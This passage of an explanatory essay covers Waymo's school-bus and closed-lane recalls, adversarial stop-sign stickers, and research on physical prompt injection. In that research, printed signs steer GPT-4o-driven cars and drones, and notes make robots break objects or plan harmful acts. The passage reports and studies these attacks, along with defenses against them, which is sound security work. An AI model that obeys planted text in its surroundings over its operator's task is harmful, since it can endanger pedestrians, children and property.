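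Another of his examples is an officer's detour that leads onto a freeway, where Waymo's cars are no longer allowed. The officer is entitled to redirect traffic, but the state is also entitled to keep the robotaxi off that road. A human driver with a restricted license could explain the problem to the officer. Better gesture recognition wouldn't help the robotaxi, because the car would already have interpreted the officer's signal correctly.

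## School buses and closed roads

The stop signals on an American school bus are much clearer than an officer's wave. When children get on or off, the bus driver turns on flashing red lights and swings out a stop arm, a small stop sign on the side of the bus. Other drivers must stop and wait until the signals are off. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly slowed or stopped for school buses, then drove past while the signals were still on.

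### Why the cars set off again

Waymo explained the cause on December 10, 2025, when it recalled 3,067 of its driving systems in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The failure had four steps.

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its signals on.
2. The car's software predicted what the bus and other road users were about to do.
3. Based on those predictions, the software classified the car as possibly blocking a "priority vehicle", which could be the school bus itself.
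4. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles. This aim took precedence over staying put, and the car set off.

Waymo's cars already had the features to keep out of the way of buses. The problems began with a software release on August 20, 2025, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior and reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

Waymo hasn't published how its cars weigh one aim against another, but a simple model with invented numbers shows how a new prediction method could have this effect. Suppose the software assigns a cost of 5 to passing a stopped school bus and a cost of 10 to holding up a priority vehicle. Let $p$ be its estimate of the probability that the car is holding one up. Staying then has an expected cost of $10p$ and going has a cost of 5, so the car goes whenever

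$$10p>5,\qquad\text{that is, whenever } p>0.5$$

If the old method typically put $p$ at 0.2 beside a stopped school bus, the car stayed. If the new method puts it at 0.6, the car goes, even though the two penalties are unchanged and the cameras detect the stop arm just as well. The ranking was already wrong under the old method, but it did no harm while the predictions were good.

If only the car's predictions improved, one bad estimate could still cause the same mistake. Waymo told NHTSA that, after its update, the car no longer prioritizes keeping out of other vehicles' way over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. In the model, that means no value of $p$ is high enough to make the car go. A strict rule like this still needs exceptions, such as when a police officer waves the car past the bus, and engineers have to decide which ones to include.

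A car trained only to imitate drivers would have had no separate aim of helping buses along, and would have stayed stopped about as often as the drivers in its training data did. Waymo researchers found in 2022 that rewarding a simulated car for avoiding collisions could weaken other habits it had learned by imitation. Similarly, in the school-bus failure, an added aim that was reasonable in itself overrode a stop signal. Waymo doesn't specify in the recall report whether the features involved were hand-written or learned from data.

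### Violations after the update

According to Waymo, the first known case was on September 22, 2025, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then kept going. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025) after an Atlanta television station showed a robotaxi driving around a school bus. Waymo's engineers found the fault that month while looking into a rise in such incidents, and the company updated the affected cars between November 5 and 17.

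The counts of violations differ, partly because they cover different incidents. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault, all for incidents between September 25 and November 14. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations by early December, whatever their cause. Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that in one of these, a student had just crossed in front of the robotaxi and was still in the road. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more violations. NHTSA thought there had probably been others, since Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week.

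Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) gives Austin's count as 20 by early January. It also dates the recall notice to November and says the recall took 3,067 robotaxis off the road. But Waymo's form is dated December 10, and every affected car already had the update by then.

The Austin district complained in a letter quoted by GovTech that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that the district counted five violations in November and one on December 1. Only the December violation certainly happened after Waymo finished updating the fleet. The district also asked Waymo to stop driving while children were going to and from school, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company whether it had done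 so. Waymo can't have complied fully, because one of its cars passed an Austin school bus at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, described that incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. While it waited, it sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the people who advise Waymo's cars from a distance. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the bus.

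From the street, this violation looked like the earlier ones, but it had a different cause. The car was right to stop and had a sensible way to handle its uncertainty, but the agent gave it a wrong answer. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't explain why. The agent was only answering a question of fact, but the car treated the answer as permission to go. Waiting a little longer does almost no harm, while passing a loading bus could kill a child, so a car could reasonably require a second confirmation before acting on a "No".

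Four other vehicles passed the bus before the robotaxi did, and one passed it afterward. If a company had trained a driving system to imitate those drivers, this stop would have provided five examples of passing a school bus with its signals on.

### The recall query

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA found that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA will assess whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March.

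The later violations show that the update did not make the cars reliably obey school buses. They also suggest that Waymo's tests before the release missed some of the situations the cars would meet. They don't show that the original fault survived, because on January 12 the car would have driven on after the agent's answer even if the update had worked as designed.

The cars did not necessarily get worse after the update, even if most of the incidents happened then. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while schools were open for roughly nine of the months between the update and the query. If NHTSA's count covers that whole period, monthly violations could have fallen by three quarters and most violations would still have come after the update.

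Waymo's defense makes such a large improvement less likely in the first few months. If the violations stopped in March, when the citations did, then most of the incidents happened in the four months or so after the update, and the monthly number in that period must have been more than half of what it was before. If some violations continued after March without citations, the drop could have been larger, but Waymo's record since then would be less reassuring. NHTSA could settle this, but it treats the total number of incidents as confidential.

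### Robotaxis in construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. In 2026, its cars entered closed freeway lanes or construction zones at least 24 times. The first two rows of the table come from Waymo's June recall report to NHTSA. The last two come from two accounts of its November recall, one by Rivers and one by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

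| Date in 2026 | Entries | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | 6 | Drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix |
| May 18 | 7 | Drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| November 9 | 3 | Entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed |

In its June recall, numbered 26E035, Waymo told NHTSA that its cars had failed to recognize construction zones, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It attributed the Phoenix incidents to the cars failing to recognize the zones. For the Bay Area incidents, it listed both causes without specifying which applied to which car.

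An observer on the road could not have told whether a car that drove between the cones had failed to detect them or had detected them and driven through anyway. With the school buses, the car's initial stop was good evidence that it had detected the bus. When a car enters a closed lane at speed, there is no similar evidence that it detected the cones.

The ranking problem is also harder here. A car should never pass a loading school bus just to be courteous, but it might be right to swerve into an empty closed lane to avoid a crash, which is a conflict between an order and safety in the first section's terms. Waymo doesn't identify the hazards its cars were avoiding, so it is hard to judge how reasonable each decision was. But even a real emergency would justify only a brief entry, and the defect Waymo reported was that its cars might enter construction zones and "drive at speed" in them.

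The June remedy addressed both causes. Waymo improved how well the cars recognize construction zones and gave those zones higher priority relative to other hazards. It also programmed the cars to slow down whenever they detected that they might be in one. Other changes improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles in construction zones and how they handle planned closures. If Waymo knows about a closure beforehand, it can keep a car away without relying on the car to recognize a sign.

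The cars returned to freeways on June 25, and every driverless car had the new software by June 29. In the November recall, numbered 26E086, the count of new incidents starts on October 1. On November 6, Waymo released another update, which Wilkins said was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". On November 9, three more cars entered closed lanes.

Waymo had also taken measures after the Phoenix incidents in April, but seven cars entered construction zones in the Bay Area within a month. So Waymo made corrections three times, and more cars entered closed lanes after each. This is stronger evidence of a general weakness than one repeat would be, because the cars failed with ramp signs in one city and cones in another, but it doesn't identify the weakness. Wilkins quotes a description of the November defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He credits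 the phrase to California's regulator, but his link leads to the recall report. The wording suggests that recognition was at least part of the problem, but it doesn't rule out another mistake of priority.

Recall 26E086 appears to cover Waymo's whole US fleet, like the hand-signal recall the company filed the same day. Rivers reported on November 30 that Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and keeping its driverless cars off freeways in the meantime.

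### California's freeway restriction

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's from the state's freeways on November 11, 2026. The ban became public on November 17. It applies to both of Waymo's driverless permits, one for carrying passengers and one for testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

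The DMV said that "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, where workers and equipment were present, posed an "imminent hazard to public safety." It considered earlier corrective measures insufficient, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). The DMV cited two incidents. Three Waymos entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass the police traffic break on Interstate 280. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the first incident to November 5.

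According to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban. The DMV has set no timetable. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority, but continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

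Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that it was working with the DMV to resume freeway driving. It also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to reconcile with 11 entries in under six weeks, or with three cars entering the same closure. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* had already argued in June that construction zones occur daily on American freeways, so a company offering freeway rides can't treat them as exceptions.

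### Why a good crash record doesn't settle the matter

Waymo's broader defense is that its cars crash much less often than human drivers. In December 2025, it claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injuries to pedestrians. Michigan Public notes that independent analyses by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. By November 2026, according to Potter, Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes. These figures are a good reason to allow the cars on the road in general, but an average over all driving is very weak evidence of what they do at a stopped school bus.

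Let $q$ be the share of a car's miles that it drives near school buses with their signals on, closures and similar official signals. Its overall crash rate is then

$$c=(1-q)\,c_{\text{ordinary}}+q\,c_{\text{signal}}$$

where $c_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the crash rate on all other miles and $c_{\text{signal}}$ is the rate near signals. Suppose human drivers have a rate of 1 in both places and that one mile in 1,000 is near a signal. A robotaxi has a rate of 0.05 on ordinary miles but 10 near signals. Its overall rate is about 0.06, so the company can truthfully claim 94% fewer crashes than human drivers, although near school buses and road crews its cars are ten times as dangerous. The numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than people in these places. But the published averages can't rule it out.

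Waymo also points out that no collisions resulted from the school-bus fault or the closed-lane incidents in its November recall. This is welcome but weak evidence, because the numbers are small. If each of the 11 closed-lane entries had independently carried a 20% chance of a collision, the chance of no collisions would still have been 9%.

In the school-bus recall, Waymo said that its sensors could still detect pedestrians while a car drove past a bus. That reduces the danger, but the sensors may not detect a child stepping out from behind the bus until very late. Stopping protects the child even if nobody has seen them. It also lets children and road workers rely on traffic staying where it should be, which they can't do if each car decides for itself whether passing is safe.

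When Waymo's Safety Board decided on the school-bus recall, it also considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Waymo gave NHTSA no figure for this, so outsiders can't check how its cars compare. Human drivers do commit the violation, as five did in Austin on January 12. A fair comparison would need the share of encounters with stopped school buses that end in a violation, for robotaxis and for human drivers on the same streets. Cameras on Austin's buses record the vehicles that pass, but calculating the share also requires a count of those that stop.

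If Waymo's cars passed school buses less often than people do, that would show only that they obey better than drivers who often disobey. Using the human rate as the standard has the same basic weakness as cloning. When Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, announced the recall, he said that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better" and didn't rely on the comparison with human drivers.

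A software release can also give thousands of robotaxis the same fault within weeks, whereas one impatient human driver who passes a school bus doesn't make thousands of others do the same. But Waymo can correct all its cars almost as quickly, as it did in November 2025, provided it has found the right fault.

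## Signs made by attackers

Waymo's cars passed school buses and drove into closed lanes without anyone trying to fool them. An attacker can mislead a machine with a sign in three ways.

1. Alter a real sign so that people still read it correctly but the machine doesn't.
2. Put up a forged sign that people and machines both read correctly.
3. Post written instructions for a machine that reads the text around it.

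Altered signs exploit errors in a car's perception, so a car with perfect vision would be immune. Forged signs work even when the car reads them correctly, because it has learned to do what drivers in its training data did at similar signs. Posted instructions mostly exploit this learned obedience too, though in tests their success has also depended on how the text looked.

### Stickers on stop signs

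An altered sign is one type of adversarial example, an input that someone has changed on purpose to make a model misread it. Kevin Eykholt and others made the best-known one by putting black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their paper, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), reports that the targeted model misread the sign in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. The model mistook the stop sign for a speed limit sign, according to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019).

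*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) appeared within months as a reply. Eykholt's target was a classifier, which names the sign in a picture. A detector first has to find the sign in a street scene. Eykholt's group shared its data with the critics, and by 2018 it had an attack on detectors as well. Both sides tested research programs, so their results couldn't show what would happen to a car on sale.

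### Tests on production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks, including the one from Eykholt's group, on four commercially available cars, all 2023 or 2024 models from popular brands. One car recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed limit signs and one recognized both. The researchers couldn't see inside the cars' software, so they designed patterns that fooled publicly available programs and checked whether the same patterns fooled the cars.

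Researchers tested 30 combinations of attack, public program, car and sign, three times each. In 28 of them, the car read the sign correctly every time. In the other two, which involved the same car, the attack made it miss a stop sign every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had mostly tested attacks made for one research program on another. The published rates didn't predict which attacks would work on cars. An attack with a published rate of 89.8% never fooled a car, while one with a rate of 18.9% did.

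Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory may be a major reason. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars store a sign and its location until they have passed it, so an attack that hides the sign fails if the car detects the sign clearly even once.

Suppose a car gets $m$ separate chances to detect a sign, and an attack works with probability $x$ on each. Then

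$$P(\text{real sign stays hidden})=x^m,\qquad P(\text{false sign registers})=1-(1-x)^m$$

With $x=0.5$ and $m=5$, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time but makes the car register a false one 97% of the time. The memory that protects real signs therefore also helps attackers create false ones. Wang and colleagues applied a formula of this kind to one published attack, using research programs that the attack had not been designed to fool. The formula gave success rates of 12% for hiding a stop sign and 64% for making one appear. They didn't try to make the production cars register false signs, so the 64% is a prediction.

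Memory can't be the whole explanation, because all six patterns the researchers tried on the one car without this lasting memory failed, and both successes were against a car that had it. Differences between the cars' software and the public programs probably matter too.

The results may also differ at normal speeds. The cars drove at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking garage, so they took about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 meters to the sign. At 30 miles per hour, they would have taken less than four. If an attack had a 90% chance of working in each second, it would hide the sign for all 22 seconds about 10% of the time, but for all four seconds about 66% of the time. The researchers judged success by the sign shown on the dashboard display, which doesn't show whether a car would have braked.

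### Forgeries that everyone can read

Wang and colleagues also put up unaltered signs on the roof to check that the cars could read them. No map listed these signs and no road authority had installed them, but the cars displayed them correctly in all 15 runs. That is the right result in a test of perception, but it also means that the cars treated a researcher's sign as they would the city's.

The car would need evidence beyond the image to tell a good copy from a real sign. It could check a map, but Wang and colleagues identified 13 brands as offering sign recognition and, for 12 of them, found no indication that the system combines the camera with any other source. A map wouldn't be enough anyway, because road crews put up genuine temporary signs that are often missing from maps. A car that ignored every unmapped sign would drive into even more construction zones.

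Most human drivers would also stop at a well-made fake stop sign, so it would be odd to criticize a car for doing the same. Machines add danger when they follow signs that a person would recognize as fake or ignore.

### CHAI

Newer models may be harder to fool with stickers. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that vision-language models are strongly robust to kinds of altered signs they have not seen before, and tries to transfer some of this robustness to smaller models that are fast enough for a car. But a model that can read signs can also read instructions an attacker writes for it. Prompt injection, already a familiar problem in chatbots, means placing instructions in material a model reads so that it treats them as orders. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tried it on drones and cars in *CHAI*.

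Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker who is an outsider. The attacker can put a printed sign or a screen where the machine's camera will see it, but can't touch the machine or break into its software. The attacker also knows what the machine is for and what standing instructions its model receives, and can test signs on the same model beforehand. This is a lot for an outsider to know, though Burbano and colleagues argue that such instructions often leak or appear in product documentation. The attacker doesn't know exactly what image the camera will take, so one sign has to work from many views.

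The method uses one language model to suggest short messages and learn from the target's responses, then searches for an appearance that makes the best messages more effective. Burbano and colleagues tested the resulting signs on four tasks.

- A drone had to make an emergency landing on an empty roof, and the attacker wanted it on a crowded one.
- A driving system called DriveLM had to choose an action from photographs of real streets. In one scene, it should have braked for pedestrians, and the attacker wanted it to go.
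- A drone system called CloudTrack had to find a police car, and the attacker wanted it to follow a decoy.
- A small robotic car had to stop behind another robot, and the attacker wanted it to drive on.

The table shows how often GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, made the attacker's choice in the first three tasks. SceneTAP is an earlier attack that designs its text for one known image. The last column uses images that were not used to design the signs.

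| Task | No attack | SceneTAP | CHAI | CHAI, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 6% | 73% | 71% |
| DriveLM | 6% | 56% | 82% | 82% |
| CloudTrack | 0% | 77% | 92% | 91% |

The other model they tested, InternVL, was harder to steer but made more mistakes even without a sign. On new driving images, it made the attacker's choice 33% of the time with no sign and 51% with one, and each figure was uncertain by about 15 percentage points. These results are much weaker evidence of an effect than those for GPT-4o.

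For the robotic car, the researchers printed the signs and photographed them through the car's own camera, in different positions and lighting. GPT-4o chose to drive on in 4% of images without a sign, 88% with a sign on the robot in front, and 93% with a sign beside the route. These rates measure decisions on camera images, not collisions. In a separate flight simulation, a sign diverted the drone to a debris-covered roof in 92% of runs. Without the sign, the drone always chose the clear roof.

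GPT-4o's written explanations suggest that it read the scene correctly. In one case it described the robot ahead, noted that moving forward could cause a collision, and then cited the sign as "suggesting it is safe to move forward." A human driver would hardly take a notice stuck to a stationary vehicle as a reason to drive into it, and even a real traffic authority's sign wouldn't justify doing so.

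CloudTrack made a different mistake. It did not confirm that a police cruiser was the car it was looking for, because the cruiser had no markings. It then accepted a civilian sports car after the attacker added the police force's name to it. The first answer was reasonable, but the two together show that the system relied completely on the label.

Two signs that plainly told DriveLM to go failed, and one of them succeeded after the researchers changed only its colors, so giving an order wasn't always enough. Wording generally mattered more than appearance, but in the landing task good wording alone succeeded 26% of the time, and improving the look raised this to 73%. In UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), Alvaro Cardenas, who co-led the research, says the team is still trying to understand why. The colors of a homemade sign are not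 evidence of whether its maker is entitled to direct traffic.

### Notices for household robots

A sign can also get a robot to do things its model would refuse if asked directly. In *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) call this an indirect environmental jailbreak. They added text to images of simulated homes and asked models to plan a robot's actions. The 3,957 harmful tasks included hurting people or animals, breaking things and invading privacy.

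Li and colleagues tested the same harmful requests in two places. The attack succeeded 29% of the time when they gave the requests directly to the model, and 57% of the time when they wrote them unchanged into the scene. The researchers think the models trust their surroundings uncritically. Another possible reason is that safety training has concentrated on requests from users.

Automatic rewording raised the rate to 75% on Qwen3-VL, the most vulnerable of six models. The lowest rate was 21%, on Claude 3.5. Other messages stopped robots from doing legitimate work, cutting the share of ordinary tasks that Qwen3-VL planned successfully from 60% to 14%. These results all come from simulation, and another language model judged whether the harmful plans had succeeded.

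*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) used photographs of real printed notes next to a robot arm. The robot had to sort plastic fruit and vegetables into baskets, and the notes told it to do something else. The notes succeeded 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A Qwen model was the most resistant here, but another version was the most vulnerable in the household tests. The messages in the household attack were developed using Qwen models, which may have made them more effective against Qwen. Neither study gives a reliable ranking of models.

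When a note succeeded, the model mentioned it in its explanation 99.9% of the time, which is good evidence that the model was obeying the note, not misperceiving what it saw. Fuller instructions from the robot's operator didn't help GPT-4o or Gemini, which were both most vulnerable when the operator had spelled out the whole sorting rule.

### Whether official wording helps

*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of official and plain wording. The researchers gave a simulated kitchen robot the job of putting three food items in the fridge, then injected an order to break two objects. They worded it as a plain order, a message claiming to come from the system in charge of the robot, or a notice that gave a hazard as the reason. They put each message either in the robot's description of its surroundings, as if it had read a sign, or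 in its task instructions.

| Message | Objects broken, order in surroundings | Objects broken, order in task | Food put away, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain order | 20% | 50% | 73% |
| Claim of authority | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Hazard notice | 70% | 60% | 37% |

Claiming authority helped when the order came from the surroundings but made no difference when the order was already in the task. This makes sense if text in the task already has the authority that official-sounding wording is meant to give a sign. But each figure for broken objects comes from only five runs with two objects each, so the difference between 20% and 50% could easily be chance.

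The effect on the robot's real job is much clearer. The robot put away 77% of the food on average without an attack, and 73% with a plain order. With a claim of authority, it put away nothing in any of ten runs. It usually abandoned its task almost at once, before it had seen enough of the kitchen to find the second object, which explains why it broke only half of the objects. In a different task that took it past more of the food, the same message succeeded 90% of the time.

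Samarakoon and colleagues offer some support, since notes that claimed authority worked on all three of their models, as did notes that forbade the correct action. Li and colleagues didn't compare an official tone with a plain one with everything else kept the same.

The hazard notices worked at least as well as the claims of authority, which is a problem for any defense based only on who is giving orders. A warning can be worth heeding whoever gives it, so the right response is often to check whether it is true. The kitchen robot accepted the notice and broke the objects.

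### Possible defenses

Samarakoon and colleagues tried three simple defenses. Telling the model to disregard text in the scene stopped 75% to 100% of the attacks, depending on the model. A second verification step stopped 85% to 100%, and covering up all text before the model saw the image stopped all of them. Sorting fruit rarely requires reading, so the robot loses little from these measures. But a car that couldn't read would miss road signs, and Burbano and colleagues point out that it would also miss a handwritten warning held up by a road worker.

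More general safeguards did worse in the household tests. Two existing defenses reduced the attack's success rate only from 75% to 52% and 65%.

Burbano and colleagues also doubt that authentication would work on public streets. A smart speaker can learn to recognize the members of one household, but a car has to respond to officials and road workers it has never met. They still think authentication is worth studying, and UC Santa Cruz lists it among the group's plans. Digital signatures could let a car verify some official orders, but not a warning from a stranger.

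Their preferred approach is for the machine to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation. For dangerous orders, the machine can do this without knowing who wrote the sign. For example, a car can refuse to drive into pedestrians no matter who tells it to. The approach is less useful when the order is harmless in itself, such as a sign to take a false detour or follow the wrong police car.

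### How practical the attacks are

The published success rates probably overstate the danger in some ways. Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker who has access to the model and knows its instructions. Nagaraja and colleagues fed the text directly to the robot's planner, and they describe their rates as an upper bound because a real robot would sometimes misread a sign. They also tested only one small model. Many of the models tested in these studies date from 2024 or 2025, so the results don't show whether newer ones resist better.

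In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put false facts into the internal description that a robot's planner relies on. This changed the robots' plans more often than their actions, because a robot can't carry out a plan that involves an object it can't find or reach. A separate collision check might similarly stop a car from carrying out a bad decision. In the kitchen simulation, though, nearly every harmful action the planner attempted was carried out.

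Attackers may also need less access than Burbano and colleagues assumed. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that requires no access to the target model or to its users' requests.

Wang, Burbano, Li, Nagaraja and their colleagues all report their own experiments, not attacks by criminals or pranksters on machines in use. Their results show that some attacks are possible, but can't be used to estimate how often anyone will try them or how much harm they would do.

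### One sign and many cars

The risk also depends on how many machines share a model. Suppose 1,000 human drivers pass a misleading sign, and each has a 5% chance of being fooled. The sign will fool about 50 of them and is very unlikely to fool them all. Now suppose 1,000 cars with identical software pass a sign that has a 5% chance of fooling that software. In the extreme case, the sign fools either every car or none. The average is still 50, but an attacker who can test signs beforehand will use only signs that work.

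This makes the 6.67% success rate on production cars less reassuring. Someone who owned the vulnerable car could have found both successful patterns by trying six patterns. Results would vary more in real conditions than in the example, because light and viewing angles change. Even so, the CHAI signs worked on GPT-4o in 71% to 91% of new images.

Variety among driving models gives some protection. The two patterns that fooled one car failed on the other car that could read stop signs. Carmakers that bought the same driving model from one supplier, as Wayve's customers may, would lose some of this protection.

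Robots that share a single model can also pass a bad order to each other. Nagaraja and colleagues tested a system in which the model chose the whole team's actions in response to one request. When they injected a hazard notice into only the first robot's observations, its teammate did some of the damage in all five runs. When they injected it into only the second robot's, the first was never affected, because the model had already chosen the first robot's action. Using a separate request for each robot stopped the original notice from spreading, but a more carefully written message still spread in one run out of five.

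One update could protect every machine that shares a model, but only if somebody notices the attack. That may take a while if the machines otherwise seem to work normally. In 13 of the 30 attacks on robot teams, the robots did all the damage the attacker wanted and still put all the food in the fridge.

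## Agents that learn whose rules count from who is punished

The kitchen robot that broke objects because of a notice had no information about how other people treated such notices, but a newcomer to an office often does. If colleagues use a door marked "No entry" all day and nobody minds, the sign is probably out of date, but if someone shouts at the first person to open the door, the rule probably still applies. In norm learning, a machine uses this kind of evidence to work out what a community punishes and acts on that, instead of copying how people respond to each signal.

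The evidence comes from sanctions, which are visible acts of disapproval or punishment for breaking a norm, such as a honk, a complaint or a fine. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes between expectations about what others typically do and expectations about what one ought to do, both of which lie behind a norm. Ordinary driving data mostly show the first kind. For example, most drivers at a junction may turn left, but nobody honks at those who turn right, because turning right breaks no norm.

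### A record of every punishment

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn from a shared record of sanctions. The agents play a simple video game in which they can zap each other with a beam. Whenever one agent has another in range, the record stores what the first agent saw and whether it fired. A zap counts as disapproval, and not firing counts as approval. Every agent can use the whole record, but none has access to the others' rewards or policies.

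Each agent learns in four steps.

1. It trains a classifier on the record. The classifier takes one frame of the game and estimates the probability that an agent in that position would zap.
2. When the agent zaps another, it earns a bonus if the classifier predicted a zap and pays a penalty if it didn't.
3. Through reinforcement learning, the agent adjusts its behavior to earn as many points as it can, counting both the game's own rewards and these bonuses.
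4. After 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game, the classifier stops learning, but the agent's behavior can still change.

The classifier minimizes

$$\mathcal L=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\Big[z_k\log\Psi(c_k)+(1-z_k)\log\big(1-\Psi(c_k)\big)\Big]$$

Here $M$ is the number of entries in the record, $c_k$ is the frame in entry $k$, $z_k$ is one if the agent zapped and zero if it didn't, and $\Psi(c_k)$ is the classifier's estimate. This is the behavioral cloning formula with a minus sign and only two possible actions. So norm learning still involves imitation, but the agent imitates how the group punishes rather than how the group behaves.

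The bonus for a zap is

$$\Omega=\begin{cases}+\alpha & \text{if } \Psi(c)\ge 0.5\\ -\beta & \text{if } \Psi(c)<0.5\end{cases}$$

In the main experiments, $\beta$ was twice $\alpha$, so the penalty for a zap that went against the group's habits was larger than the reward for one that conformed. Agents learn to obey to avoid being zapped, since nothing in the formula rewards obedience. The first zap freezes its target for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards deducts 10 points and removes the target from the game for another 25 steps. The bonus makes the punishments more consistent, which makes the rules easier to learn.

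Vinitsky and colleagues used two games in which agents do better if they agree on what work to do. In the first, 16 agents eat red, green and blue berries. Each color grows faster the more of the field it covers, so everyone gains if the group plants a single color. But half the agents prefer red and half prefer green, and planting takes time away from eating. In the second game, apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution. In both games, agents take on the color of their latest work and tend to turn gray if they only eat, so others can spot shirkers without having watched them.

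The comparison agents used the same reinforcement learning algorithm without the classifier or the bonus. Groups with the classifier earned more on average over 20 runs of the berry game and ten of the cleaning game. They also agreed more, and in the berry game the leading color covered more than half of the field on average. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the groups did better because agents used punishment differently, not because they punished less.

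The groups didn't always agree on a good rule. Some settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. If agents happen to plant blue early and zap those who don't, the classifiers learn this habit and the bonuses reinforce it. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a "bandwagon" effect and accept that in some games their method might produce only harmful or unfair norms.

When the classifier kept learning, earnings rose early and then fell, so they had to freeze it. One possible reason for the fall is that once agents stop misbehaving, the classifier gets no new examples of misbehavior and loses its ability to recognize it. But a frozen classifier can't learn new rules, such as one introduced yesterday or a police officer's order that lasts only 40 seconds.

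### The chieftains of Skymeadow

*Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) adds officials, which the berry game lacks, and tests whether an agent can work out which of them a community obeys. The simulated village, Skymeadow, has up to five kinds of fruit. At the start of each round, one or more "Chieftains" announce which fruit everyone should harvest. The other villagers follow a fixed program and criticize anyone who harvests the wrong fruit. The agent being tested is a newcomer that runs on a language model and starts with only the instruction to be a good citizen.

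All the chieftains have the same title, so the newcomer can't use titles to tell which one matters. A component called the normative module has it ask two questions about each action it is considering. Would the community criticize this? Would each chieftain? The module then gives more weight to chieftains whose answers match the community's, using a method called the Weighted Majority Algorithm. In the standard version, every chieftain $j$ starts with a weight $w_j=1$, and after each round

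$$w_j\leftarrow\begin{cases}w_j & \text{if the chieftain's verdict matched the community's}\\ \eta\,w_j & \text{if it didn't}\end{cases}$$

where $\eta$ is a number between zero and one. Suppose there are three chieftains, $\eta$ is one half, and the villagers always side with Chieftain Ophilia. After four rounds in which the other two were wrong, each of them has a weight of 1/16, and Ophilia has 89% of the total.

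When all the villagers followed the same chieftain out of several, the newcomer with the module harvested that chieftain's fruit at least 90% of the time in every version. Without the module, the same language model often failed to settle on the right fruit, especially when there were few villagers to criticize it.

The other experiment had only one chieftain, and nobody obeyed her. She told everyone to harvest apples, but the villagers harvested something else and criticized anyone who picked apples. With one villager, the newcomer with the module still picked apples fairly often, which is reasonable when only one villager contradicted the chieftain. With five villagers, it almost stopped. The newcomer without the module kept picking many apples despite the criticism, much as a mimic would keep responding to a title.

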